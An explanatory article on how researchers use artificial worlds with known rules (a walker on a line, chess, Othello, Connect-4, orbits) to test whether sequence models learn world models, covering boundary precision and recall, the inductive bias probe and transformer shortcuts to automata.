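# Lattices, board games and orbits as tests of what sequence models learn about the world

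## Worlds with known rules and what they are for

A sequence model is a program that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Large language models, the best-known kind, predict pieces of text. Good predictions are not enough to show what a model has learned about the things its text describes. This is hard to check with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the complete state of affairs behind a news story and compare it with what is inside the network. Some researchers therefore use testbeds, which are artificial worlds whose rules they know completely, such as a board game, a street map or a few planets circling a star. They train a model on sequences generated from those rules, then compare the model with the rules to see whether it has learned them or found some other way to predict well.

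### Tokens, training and the transformer

The items in a sequence are called tokens. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a token of ordinary text as a word or part of a word; in a testbed, a token may be a chess square or a compass direction. In next-token prediction, the model assigns a probability to each token that could follow the tokens so far. To generate a sequence, one draws a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats.

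The models are neural networks, which consist of many small computing units that multiply their inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, and pass the results on. These results are called activations, and they differ from input to input. Pre-training sets the weights by having the network predict the next token at every point in a very large set of sequences, and repeatedly adjusting them to make the actual next tokens more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on another, usually much smaller set of examples, often for a different task.

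Most of the networks in this research are transformers, the architecture of today's large language models. In each of a transformer's layers, a mechanism called attention lets every position in the sequence draw on earlier positions, and a second step processes each position separately. Older recurrent networks read one token at a time and carry a running summary forward, which gives them an obvious place to track a changing situation. A transformer has no such summary and works from the whole history in a small number of layers.

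### A walker on a line

A very simple testbed has a walker on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. The walker starts at 1. At each step it calls out "left", "right" or "stay" and then does so, never leaving the line. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained models on such calls for lines of two to five positions. In *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), an MIT news article about that work, Vafa describes a frog on a row of lily pads and a listener who hears its calls without knowing how many pads there are.

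A world's state is everything about its present that affects what can happen next. In this world, the state is the walker's position, and how the walker got there makes no difference. A transition is a step from one state to the next, and a short table of transitions gives this world's complete rules.

| Position | after "left" | after "stay" | after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not allowed | 1 | 2 |
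| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | not allowed |

A world of this kind is a deterministic finite automaton, meaning that it has finitely many states and each allowed move from a state leads to exactly one next state. The transition rule is usually written as a function δ, where δ(3, right) = 4 means that moving right from state 3 leads to state 4. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) add a "reject" state. Every forbidden move leads to it and no move leads out, so a sequence is valid if it never reaches that state. Chess and Othello also fit the definition, with vastly more states, but orbits do not because positions and velocities vary continuously.

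Even this small line has the features that make these tests tricky. Many histories lead to the same state. For example, "right, right" and "right, stay, right, right, left" both end at position 3, and the 14,411 legal sequences of ten calls all end at one of five positions. Different states can also allow the same next calls. Positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow the same three, so only longer continuations distinguish them. For example, two rights in a row are possible from 2 and 3 but not from 4. Finally, because forbidden calls never occur, the position always equals one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts, regardless of their order.

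### Chess first, then Othello

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, proposed chess, where the exact state is known after every move, as a test of whether a language model tracks a situation as it changes. They wrote each move as its starting and ending squares, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes the two tokens f1 and b5. After part of a game, a researcher can enter f1 alone and check whether the model's next token is a square that the piece on f1 can move to. If that piece is a bishop, a prediction of g1 would suggest that the model has not registered it, since bishops do not move sideways.

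Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied the idea to Othello, which has simpler rules than chess but far too many possible games to memorise. They asked whether a network that predicts legal moves holds only "surface statistics" (a long list of correlations among moves) or a model of the process that produces the moves. Their network, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, with one arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares on which players place discs. Nothing in the input marked two squares as neighbours or showed that there was a board. Li and colleagues looked for a representation of the board in the network's activations, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues had judged their model by its answers.

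### The procedure and what it buys

Later work varies the world and the test but keeps the same procedure. Researchers write the rules as a program, use it to generate sequences, train a model on the sequences alone, and compare the model with the rules. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) treats the last step as checking whether the world model implicit in the network is consistent with the one that generated the data. For the walker, Vafa, Chang and colleagues generated sequences of 100 calls, drawing each call at random from the legal ones. Their ten million training tokens made up a hundred thousand sequences out of more than 10⁴³ legal ones, so a model that does well on new sequences of this length cannot have stored them whole.

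The first advantage of knowing the rules is that they provide a ground truth for every input, including inputs that no record contains. A chess record shows only the move the player made, but a program that implements the rules can determine whether a different move proposed by a model is legal, whichever piece it moves. No such program exists for text, where a continuation that differs from the original may be wrong or may be another good sentence.

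Known rules also make training data easy to generate. Li and colleagues found about 140,000 championship Othello games in online archives, but they produced 20 million games for training by choosing legal moves at random. With that much data, a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation when a model fails.

Because researchers generate the data, they can also choose what to leave out of training. To check whether Othello-GPT was reproducing memorized games, Li and colleagues retrained it without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. On games excluded from training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. This rules out memorization of whole games as an explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that some of the same boards can still arise in training through other orders of moves.

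An oracle here is a comparison model that receives the true state. Toshniwal and colleagues used a partial oracle, a chess model that received the type of the moving piece with every move. Vafa, Chang and colleagues used a full one, which fits functions of the true state to the same few examples that the tested model receives. If the oracle also does badly, the test is too hard or too noisy to reveal a flaw in the trained model. If the oracle does well and the trained model does not, the examples were sufficient and the trained model used them poorly.

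### Three meanings of "world model"

Whether a model passes depends on what "world model" means. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) finds no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. It defines one as a compressed model of how the states of the physical world change, built with finite computing resources. It also separates researchers who want such a model mainly for understanding the present from those who want it mainly for predicting the future, and it sides with understanding. The paper is concerned with robots and video, where nobody has the full state to compare against. In a testbed the full state is available, so the term can be defined more precisely, and three meanings matter.

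One is good prediction. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes its core as predicting the next state from a state and an action. Models in these testbeds receive only moves, not states, so the nearest equivalent is predicting which moves can come next.

"World model" can also mean an internal encoding of the state. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, who co-wrote the Othello paper, use this meaning in a later note, *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). They require that some simple function, such as a linear one, recover the state, or a simplified version of it, from the network's activations. They refuse to infer a world model from accuracy, because a program could predict tic-tac-toe boards perfectly from a table of move sequences, and it would be odd to credit the table with a model of the game.

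The remaining meaning concerns how a model handles a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues describe a world model as a set of states and a mapping from each input sequence to one of them. They say a network has learned a world model if it tends to generalise by state. After fine-tuning on a few examples of a new task, it should treat all sequences that lead to the same state alike. From here on, "world model" alone refers to this mapping, with rules that depend only on the state. "Prediction", "encoding" and "generalisation" name the three kinds of evidence that a network has learned one.

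A lookup table can predict the walker's calls perfectly without encoding its position. The table has one row for each legal history, and each row lists the calls that may follow. For histories of ten calls, it needs 14,411 rows. No entry stands for "position 3", and the rows for two histories that end there are no more related than any other two rows.

A network can also encode the state without using it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg imagine a network whose activations have two parts, where one contains the state and the output depends only on the other. A researcher could find the walker's position in the activations, yet the network may still call illegal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg therefore also require a causal link between the encoding and the output, and they require the encoding to be more than a copy of something already plain in the data. The five-position line is a poor test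 of this last requirement, because the position is one plus the number of rights minus the number of lefts, which a linear function can compute directly from the raw calls.

Generalisation can fail even where both of the others succeed. Suppose that a network has, by its output, sorted every history into "left end", "right end" or "neither", which is all it needs to name the legal calls. Its earlier layers may well contain the exact position. We then fine-tune it, using only a handful of labelled histories, on a new task in which a lamp is on when the walker is at 2 and off when it is at 3 or 4. A learner that uses position can apply the label from one history ending at 2 to all the others that end there, but one that relies on the three-way sorting groups 2, 3 and 4 together and will tend to spread the labels to the wrong histories.

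### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a computation that predicts well on the training distribution without following the world's rules step by step or in full. Some shortcuts are exactly right. A transformer that applied the rules one call at a time would need about one layer per call, but Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that far fewer are enough. The transformer can merge "right, right" into a single instruction to go two places, and merging pairs, then pairs of pairs, gets through 100 calls in seven rounds. Other shortcuts are right only where the training data were dense. In one task, networks had to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s. Flipping a two-way switch at each 1 solves this for any sequence. The transformers apparently counted all the 1s and then converted the total to odd or even, which works for totals that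 were common in training. When Liu and colleagues changed the share of 1s in the test sequences so that unfamiliar totals came up, the transformers' accuracy fell, while a recurrent network stayed at 100% on the same sequences.

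## Why correct next steps are weak evidence, and two stricter tests

The most common check on these models is the next-token test, which measures how often, across many partial sequences, the model's most probable next token is legal in the true state. The test is weak because a shortcut can give the right next token almost everywhere. On the five-position line it is nearly useless, because "stay" is legal at every position and a program that outputs "stay" after every history scores 100%.

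### Exactly right and nearly right

A theorem supports the idea of testing a model on single next steps. Vafa, Chen and colleagues say a model recovers an automaton if, after every legal history, it can generate exactly the continuations that the rules allow from the current state. They prove that a model does this if and only if, after every legal history, it gives every legal next token a probability above zero and every illegal one a probability of zero.

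A next token is a continuation of length one, so a model that gets all continuations right also gets all next tokens right. To prove the converse, consider any longer continuation. It is legal exactly when each of its tokens is legal at its turn, because no move leads out of the reject state. The model can generate it exactly when each token has a positive probability at its turn. So a model that gets every next token right also gets every longer continuation right.

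The proof requires agreement on every token after every history, which no experiment can establish. Researchers sample some histories, check the model's top prediction after each one, and find that 99% or 99.9% of these predictions are legal. The theorem gives no guarantee for such a model, and Vafa, Chen and colleagues use a game they call cumulative Connect-4 to show how little a score of 99% can mean.

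Two players take turns dropping disks into a vertical grid with seven columns and n rows. A disk falls to the lowest free place in its column, and a column is a legal move if it holds fewer than n disks. Unlike in ordinary Connect-4, four in a row does not win, and play continues until the grid is full, after 7n moves. The state is the number of disks in each column.

A program that ignores the game and picks one of the seven columns at random for each move can make an illegal move only if some column is full. With n rows, each column holds between 0 and n disks, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states, and in n⁷ of them no column is full. The share of states in which every move is legal is therefore (n/(n + 1))⁷, which is 34% with six rows, 93% with 100 rows and 99.3% with 1,000 rows. The program has no information about the grid at any size. Its score rises only because a taller grid has a smaller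 share of states in which that information affects which moves are legal.

### Telling states apart by what can follow

The random program's shortcomings show up only over longer stretches of play. Two grids may both have room in every column, but if column 5 has three free places in one and ten in the other, only the second has room for four more disks there.

The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the late 1950s about formal languages, generalizes this. Two histories are equivalent if the same continuations are legal after both. A set of sequences has a deterministic finite automaton exactly when its histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. So for any two of its states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, though that continuation may be long. On the five-position line, the classes are the five positions.

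Positions 3 and 4 allow the same next calls, but the sequence "left, left, left" distinguishes them. Of the 27 sequences of three calls, 21 are possible from both positions, and "left, left, left" is the only one possible from 4 but not from 3.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues call the set of continuations that are legal from both states the Myhill-Nerode interior of the pair. The Myhill-Nerode boundary of 4 against 3 is the set of continuations that are legal from 4 but not from 3, each ending at the first call that is illegal from 3. It includes "left, left, left" and "left, stay, left, left". The order of the pair matters, because the boundary of 3 against 4 includes "right, right", which takes a walker from 3 to the right end but is illegal from 4.

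The interior can be very large. For one pair of cumulative Connect-4 grids that allow the same next moves, it contains about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves. The continuations in the boundary range from four to 30 moves. A model that confused these two grids would appear correct on nearly all of that play.

### Boundary precision and recall

The remedy is to score a model at the boundary, where the size of the interior has no effect. Write W(q) for the continuations that are legal from state q, and M(s) for those that the model accepts after history s. Choose two states q₁ and q₂, and a history leading to each, s₁ and s₂. The rules determine a true boundary B_W, made of continuations legal from q₁ and not from q₂. The model has a boundary of its own, B_M, made in the same way from the continuations that it accepts after s₁ and not after s₂. Two fractions compare them:

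boundary recall = |B_W ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B_W|

boundary precision = |B_M ∩ (W(q₁) \ W(q₂))| / |B_M|

The vertical bars give the size of a set, and the backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". Recall is the share of true differences the model reproduces between the states. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

Suppose that s₁ leads to position 4 and s₂ to position 3, and that a model handles s₁ correctly but treats s₂ as if it had led to position 2. Every continuation in the true boundary takes the walker three places left of its start. The model accepts these after s₁ and rejects them after s₂, so its recall is 1 despite the error. But its own boundary includes "left, left", which it rejects after s₂ even though a walker at position 3 can make those moves. All the other continuations in its boundary are wrong in the same way, so its precision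 is 0.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues build two metrics from these fractions. The sequence compression metric uses two different histories that lead to the same state. Their legal continuations are identical, so the true boundary is empty and recall is undefined. The model's boundary should also be empty. Precision is 1 if it is, and 0 if the model accepts even one continuation after one history but not the other. The sequence distinction metric uses histories that lead to different states, and has both precision and recall.

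The random Connect-4 program shows why one needs both metrics. It accepts the same moves after every history, so it has perfect compression but a distinction recall of 0 for every pair of different states.

Nobody can list all the continuations that a transformer accepts, so Vafa, Chen and colleagues sample them. To test compression, they generate 30 full continuations from the model after one history and check whether the model also accepts each of them after the other history. A single rejection counts as failure. Thirty samples may miss a continuation that the model would reject, so the published compression scores are upper bounds. Long continuations matter in practice as well as in theory. A transformer trained on random walks through the streets of Manhattan scored 100% on compression with continuations cut to a single token and 50% with full continuations.

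### What counts as accepting a move

These definitions treat a token as possible if its probability is above zero. A neural network of this kind gives every token some probability, so under these definitions it would accept every sequence. Vafa, Chen and colleagues therefore set a threshold of 1%. The model accepts a continuation if every token in it has a probability above that threshold, given the tokens before it.

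This choice causes no problem for the walker. Each legal call is equally likely in its training sequences, so a good model gives each one a probability of about a third, or a half at the ends of the line. The choice can cause problems where some legal moves are rare. A model trained on skilled play may be right to give a legal but terrible move a probability of 0.5%, and the metric then counts that move as impossible under the model. Small fluctuations can also count as large errors. If a move has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after another that reaches the same state, that difference is enough to fail the compression test.

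The scores depend heavily on the threshold. For the random-walk transformer, a threshold of 0.10 gives a compression score of 0.16 and a distinction recall of 1.00, while a threshold of one in a million gives 0.99 and 0.11. With the high threshold, some legal moves are rejected after one history and accepted after another. With the very low one, almost every move is accepted, so histories look alike whether or not they lead to the same state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every setting, and no threshold they tried gives a perfect result. At one in ten thousand, however, the same model scores 0.79 on compression and 0.97 on distinction recall, much better than at 0.01. They also tried accepting only the few highest-ranked tokens, or the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, and again found no model that recovered the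 map. The finding that these models fall short seems solid to the extent that it survives all these changes, but the size of the shortfall depends on the choice of threshold, which is a convention.

The main restriction they name is that the metrics also need a world with finitely many states and definite rules about which tokens may follow. An orbit has neither finitely many states nor such rules.

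### Learning from a few examples

Compression and distinction test a model on the task it was trained for. A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues introduced the inductive bias probe, which tests what the model does with a new task, or what the previous section called generalisation.

The motivation is the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Suppose that a learner sees labels of 0 or 1 for a few histories and must guess the label of another. If any labelling is possible, each one that fits the examples and gives the new history a 1 has a counterpart that fits them equally well but gives it a 0. Averaged over all labellings, every learner is right half the time. A learner can therefore beat chance on some kinds of function only by doing worse than chance on others. The functions it tends to choose when several fit the examples are its inductive bias.

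A world model also narrows the set of possible functions from histories to labels. There are 2¹⁴⁴¹¹ ways to label the walker's 14,411 legal histories of ten calls with 0s and 1s, but only 32 if the label can depend only on the final position. A network that has learned the walker's world should favour those 32, which can be tested by giving it small labelled sets and checking how it labels the remaining histories.

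For worlds with finitely many states, the researchers assign 0 or 1 to each state by coin toss. They draw 100 histories, label each with the value of the state it leads to, and fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples. They repeat this process with new coin tosses and a fresh copy until they have 100 fine-tuned networks, then run all of them on the same held-out histories.

No answer key enters the score. If the examples happen to contain no history that ends at position 5, either label for position 5 is a fair guess. What a state-based learner cannot do is give different labels to two histories that both end there. The scores therefore compare a network's outputs with one another. Write φ(x) for the state that history x leads to, m_D(x) for the output on x of the network fine-tuned on dataset D, and E for an average over datasets and pairs of histories:

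R-IB = E[ 1 if m_D(x) = m_D(x′), otherwise 0 | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1 if m_D(x) = m_D(x′), otherwise 0 | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ]

The condition after the vertical bar restricts the average to pairs of histories in the same state or in different states. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is the rate at which the network gives equal outputs to histories in the same state. D-IB, the inductive bias towards distinguishing state, is the rate at which it gives different outputs to histories in different states.

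Suppose histories a and b share one state, c and d share another, and there are only two fine-tuned networks. For a, b, c and d, the first network outputs 0, 0, 1, 1 and the second outputs 1, 0, 1, 1. R-IB uses the two pairs that share a state. The first network gives matching outputs for both pairs and the second only for c and d, so R-IB is 3/4, or 0.75. D-IB uses the four pairs that do not share a state. The first network gives different outputs for all four. The second does so only for the two pairs that contain b, because it outputs 1 for a, c and d. That makes six differences in eight comparisons, so D-IB is also 0.75.

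### Why the scores need rescaling

The same small case shows why nobody should read a raw D-IB on its own. Suppose the coin gave the two states the labels 0 and 1 in the first run, and 1 and 1 in the second. A learner that followed the state perfectly would output 0, 0, 1, 1 and then 1, 1, 1, 1. Its R-IB would be 1, but its D-IB would be only 0.5, because the two states have the same label in the second run. The flawed learner's one mistake, on b, raised its D-IB to 0.75.

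If each state's label is set by a fair coin flip, two different states get the same label half the time over many runs. This determines the raw scores of three simple learners if the examples cover every state.

| Learner | Raw R-IB | Raw D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| gives all histories the same output | 1 | 0 |
| tosses a coin for each history | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| follows the true state | 1 | 0.5 |

A raw R-IB of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance, while a raw D-IB of 0.5 is the best a state-based learner can expect. Vafa, Chang and colleagues publish rescaled versions of both scores, but their paper is inconsistent about whether higher scores are better. In the appendix, 0 means perfect accuracy and 1 means random guessing, but large values are also said, in the same sentence, to mean a stronger bias towards the state. In the caption of the results table, 1 is perfect and 0 is the level of an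 uninformative model.

The published numbers fit the caption. A recurrent network without pre-training scored 0.228 on R-IB for Othello, the lowest value in the Othello results. If 0 were perfect, this untrained network would outperform every trained one on this measure. The paper gives no formula for rescaling the raw scores, but doubling the raw R-IB and subtracting 1, and doubling the raw D-IB, would match the caption and give the state-based learner a score of 1 on both. All probe scores from here on follow the caption, so higher is better.

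Rescaling does not fix the weakness of D-IB, because a learner that predicts by coin toss still gets the same score as one that uses the state. The untrained recurrent network scored 0.990 on D-IB. Only the two scores together can identify a learner that follows the state, much as the boundary test needs both precision and recall.

The held-out histories also need to be chosen carefully, because in ordinary Othello records, two games that reach the same board nearly always consist of the same moves in a different order. A network that only checked for reordered moves would appear to recognise when two games had reached the same board. To block this shortcut, Vafa, Chang and colleagues picked a single board that many ten-move openings reach, and used the 210 legal orders of moves that lead to it, along with their shorter beginnings. As a result, all the Othello scores come from one small family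 of openings.

### When states vary continuously

Two planets are never in exactly the same state, so for orbits the probe needs degrees of similarity. Vafa, Chang and colleagues replace equality of outputs with what they call extrapolative predictability:

Î(x, x′) = −min over h of E[ ℓ( h(m_D(x)), m_D(x′) ) ]

Here h is a rule for guessing the output on x′ from the output on x, ℓ is a measure of error, and the average runs over the fine-tuning datasets. In the orbit experiments, h copies the output on x as its guess for x′, and ℓ is the squared difference. The quantity is then the negative of the average squared difference between the network's outputs on the two inputs, so more similar outputs score higher.

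A number like this has no natural scale. The oracle supplies one by fitting the best function of the true state from a permitted class, such as linear functions, to the same small datasets. Its own predictability, I*, shows how alike the outputs on two inputs ought to be for a learner that generalises from the state. The probe sorts pairs of inputs into bins by their value of I* and averages the network's Î within each bin:

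IB(s₁, s₂) = E[ Î(x, x′) | s₁ ≤ I*(x, x′) ≤ s₂ ]

In a plot of the network's values against the oracle's, the curve for a network that behaves like the oracle lies on the 45-degree line. The plot can show whether a network gives different outputs for inputs in nearly the same state, or similar outputs for inputs in very different states. Vafa, Chang and colleagues found both faults in a transformer trained on orbits. R-IB and D-IB are the special case in which the oracle has only two possible values for a pair of inputs, one for equal states and one for different states, so the curve becomes two points.

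Labeling every state by coin toss is impossible here too, so the orbit datasets use random linear functions of the six numbers that make up the state. For each dataset, the researchers draw 50 such functions and keep the one whose outputs best preserve the order of the distances between states. Otherwise, two very different states could easily get almost the same label, and even the oracle's predictions would reveal little. The researchers divide the oracle's distances into 20 bins and report similar results whether the oracle is a linear function or a small neural network.

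### Testing for a coarser grouping

A poor score shows that a network does not generalise by state, but not what it generalises by instead. For lattices and Othello, Vafa, Chang and colleagues test one candidate, the next-token partition, which groups together all states that have the same legal next tokens. On the five-position line, this gives the three groups from the lamp example, with positions 2, 3 and 4 together. The candidate is plausible because pre-training rewarded the network only for predicting next tokens.

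They test for it by splitting D-IB in two. The first part averages over pairs of histories in different states that have the same legal next tokens, such as positions 2 and 4. The second averages over pairs whose legal next tokens differ, such as 1 and 4. The two parts are equal for a learner that follows the true state. A learner that follows only the partition never separates pairs with the same legal next tokens, so the first part drops to 0 while the second stays high.

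All five kinds of network tested scored lower on pairs with the same next tokens than on other pairs, both on the line and in Othello. On the line, the transformer scored 0.626 on pairs with the same next tokens and 0.710 on the others. This shows at most a lean towards the partition by next tokens, because a network that used only that partition would score near 0 on the first kind of pair. The gap is also only about 1.6 times the combined standard error, so the claim that every gap is statistically significant must depend on the two scores rising and falling together across fine-tuning runs. The gap in Othello is wider.

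On the line, the gap could also come from distance alone. Positions 2, 3 and 4 are neighbours, so the three pairs among them are 1.3 places apart on average, compared with 2.3 for the seven pairs that the partition separates. A network that gave nearby positions similar outputs would show the same gap even if it ignored which moves are legal.

### How far the result depends on the fine-tuning

The probe's scores depend on both the network and how it is fine-tuned. The standard fine-tuning settings are 100 examples and 100 training steps. On Othello, Vafa, Chang and colleagues varied each setting while holding the other at 100, and the transformer's scores changed as follows.

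| Setting | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| 10 examples | 0.862 | 0.363 |
| 50 examples | 0.721 | 0.610 |
| 100 examples | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| 500 examples | 0.578 | 0.853 |
| 10 steps | 0.775 | 0.585 |
| 50 steps | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| 500 steps | 0.714 | 0.629 |

The transformer's results depend heavily on the number of examples but hardly change with the number of steps after the first 50. With ten examples, the high R-IB and low D-IB suggest that the network gives nearly every input the same output, which is reasonable given only ten labels. With 500, it separates different boards far more often but also separates histories that lead to the same board.

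This second change is evidence against the network regardless of which setting one prefers. A learner that tracked the board would give the same outputs for histories with the same board, whether it had seen ten examples or 500, so its R-IB would stay at 1. None of the five kinds of network comes close to 1 on both scores at any setting tried. Comparisons between networks are less reliable, because the ranking changes with the number of examples. The transformer has the highest R-IB of the five with ten examples but only the third highest with 500, behind Mamba and Mamba-2, two newer designs that carry a running summary forward as recurrent networks do.

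The evidence that the scores predict performance on new tasks is weaker than Vafa, Chang and colleagues suggest. They fine-tuned their Othello networks to predict three properties of the board, such as which colour has more pieces, and correlated the accuracy with the ratio R-IB / (1 − D-IB). They print the correlations without their signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, and conclude that networks with better probe scores do better on the new tasks. Calculated from the paper's tables, the correlations over all ten listed networks, five pre-trained and five not, are about these sizes but negative. They are also negative for the five pre-trained networks alone. The clearest example is the untrained recurrent network, whose near-random outputs give it a ratio of about 23, by far the highest, although it had the lowest accuracy on two of the three tasks. The problem may be the ratio, which noise inflates,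 rather than the probe itself, but these correlations are not evidence that a good probe score leads to good performance on new tasks.

A low score also has more than one possible cause. The network may have no usable encoding of the state, or it may have one that 100 steps of fine-tuning fail to draw on. The probe cannot distinguish these cases. The difference matters little to someone adapting the network to a new task with little data, but it matters a lot to someone who wants to know what the network learned in pre-training. An advantage of the probe over tests that read the state from a network's activations is that it does not depend on how one describes the state. Whether one labels an Othello square as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, the same histories share a board, so the scores are the same.

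Vafa, Chang and colleagues stress that a limitation of the probe is that somebody must propose a world model before it can start. Both the random labels and the division of pairs into same and different require a list of states. One can compare several proposals, as they did with the true state and the next-token partition, but a network that groups histories in a way nobody has thought of will score badly on all of them. They leave a method for working out the grouping from the network's behaviour to future research.

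## Lattices and street maps

Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the line: a plain recurrent network, a transformer, Mamba, Mamba-2 and an LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its running summary). With five positions, every network's top prediction was legal 100% of the time, but their scores on the inductive bias probe differed widely. As a baseline, the researchers ran the probe on untrained copies, which started from random weights and learned only from the labelled histories. In each cell below, the first number is for the untrained copy and the second for the pre-trained network.

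| Network | R-IB | D-IB | Extra agreement at the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.346, 0.574 | 0.749, 0.803 | 5, 19 |
| LSTM | 0.456, 0.782 | 0.718, 0.921 | 9, 35 |
| Transformer | 0.268, 0.483 | 0.742, 0.677 | under 1, 8 |
| Mamba | 0.260, 0.571 | 0.771, 0.866 | 2, 22 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.244, 0.617 | 0.785, 0.864 | 1, 24 |

The last column can be calculated from the two scores if the rescaling inferred in the previous section is correct. It shows how much more often, in percentage points, a network gives the same label to two histories that end at the same position than to two that end at different positions. A learner that tracks the state scores 50. Labeling histories by coin toss or giving them all the same label scores 0, so this figure avoids the weakness of D-IB.

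The pre-trained transformer gives equal labels to 74% of pairs that share a position and to 66% of pairs that do not. This difference of 8 percentage points is about the same as that of an LSTM with no pre-training. Pre-training helped every network by this measure, but helped the transformer least.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture, because the networks also differ in depth. The recurrent network and the LSTM have two layers, the transformer has 12, and the Mamba networks have 24 smaller ones. All of them received the same short fine-tuning, which may suit some depths better than others.

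### More positions, lower scores

Vafa, Chang and colleagues repeated the experiment on lines of two, three and four positions. Scores were high on the short lines and fell as the number of positions grew, and the transformer did worse than the other networks throughout. Every version is a one-dimensional line and only the number of positions changes, although the MIT news article about this work refers to dimensions.

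Part of the fall may occur because pre-training doesn't always require a network to work out the exact position. With two or three positions, each has its own set of legal calls, so the network must know the exact position to predict them. With four, the two middle positions allow the same calls, and with five, the three middle ones do. The network can then predict perfectly while treating these positions as one, as the next-token partition does.

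The split of D-IB supports this to a limited degree.

| Network | D-IB, same legal calls | D-IB, different legal calls | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.740 | 0.844 | 0.104 |
| LSTM | 0.873 | 0.952 | 0.079 |
| Transformer | 0.626 | 0.710 | 0.084 |
| Mamba | 0.764 | 0.933 | 0.169 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.778 | 0.920 | 0.142 |

Something other than merging positions with the same legal calls must account for most of the transformer's low scores. If merging were the main reason, the transformer should have the widest gap, but it has one of the narrowest. It also has the lowest score on pairs with different legal calls, which it had to tell apart during pre-training.

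### Position by counting

The transformer's low scores are surprising because position on this line is easy to compute. The data contain no blocked calls, so the position is always 1 + R − L, where R and L are the numbers of rights and lefts so far.

One transformer layer can compute this sum. If a right counts as +1, a left as −1 and a stay as 0, attention can average all earlier calls to get (R − L)/t after t calls. The second step of the layer can then multiply by t. A 12-layer transformer therefore has ample capacity to find the position, and 100 labelled histories almost certainly include each of the five positions many times. The histories in the probe also resemble those in pre-training, so unfamiliar data is not the explanation either.

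One possible cause, which Vafa, Chang and colleagues did not test, is that fine-tuning uses the average without correcting it for length. At position 3, the average is 0.2 after ten calls and 0.02 after a hundred. To identify the legal calls, a network only has to correct for length well enough to recognise the two ends, so pre-training does not require it to represent position 3 by the same number at every length. A fine-tuned network that uses the uncorrected average will give different labels to histories that end at the same position.

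Another possibility is that the network stores the position as a single number, but fine-tuning learns only a cut-off on that number, such as "1 for positions above 3". The probe assigns labels by coin toss. Cut-offs and constant labels cover all four possible patterns on a line of two positions, but only six of eight on three, eight of 16 on four, and ten of 32 on five. This would tend to lower D-IB as positions are added, even if the network tracked position perfectly. R-IB would stay at 1, however, because two histories with the same position would fall on the same side of any cut-off. The transformer's R-IB is 0.483, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

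The line experiment therefore suggests that a transformer trained on legal moves may not learn an encoding of position that a small amount of fine-tuning can use, even when that encoding would be a simple sum. It is poor evidence that transformers cannot track a position.

### How a few layers replace many steps

Counting lefts and rights no longer gives the position once walls can block a move, because the order of the moves then matters. Liu and colleagues study a version of the line in which "left" at the left end is allowed but does nothing. From position 1, the left end, "left, right" ends at 2 and "right, left" ends at 1.

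Liu and colleagues' general method, which merges 100 calls in seven rounds, works here too. It represents each call as a list of the walker's new position from each starting position. On a walled line of five positions, "right" is (2, 3, 4, 5, 5) and "left" is (1, 1, 2, 3, 4). Doing "right" and then "left" gives (1, 2, 3, 4, 4). A layer can combine two neighbouring lists without using the walker's current position, and the next layer can combine the results. Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton. The number of layers grows as the logarithm of the sequence length, and the width grows only polynomially with the number of states.

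Many automata need even less depth. Krohn and Rhodes published a proof in 1965 that any finite automaton can be broken down into a chain of simpler ones. For a large class, called solvable automata, each component is either a counter that returns to zero after a fixed number of steps or a memory cell that an input can overwrite. One transformer layer can simulate either type. Liu and colleagues use this to build transformers for all solvable automata, whose depth depends on the number of states and not on the length of the sequence.

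The exceptions include keeping track of five objects as someone swaps them. Liu and colleagues prove that no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width can simulate such an automaton on inputs of every length, unless the problem classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. Roughly, TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates can count, and NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe the classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

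Two layers are enough for the walled line, for any number of positions and any sequence length, provided that the network can also take the maximum of several numbers in one step. The construction finds the last time the walker was at a wall. The walker has not reached a wall since then, so its current position is that wall's position plus the number of later steps right, minus the number of later steps left.

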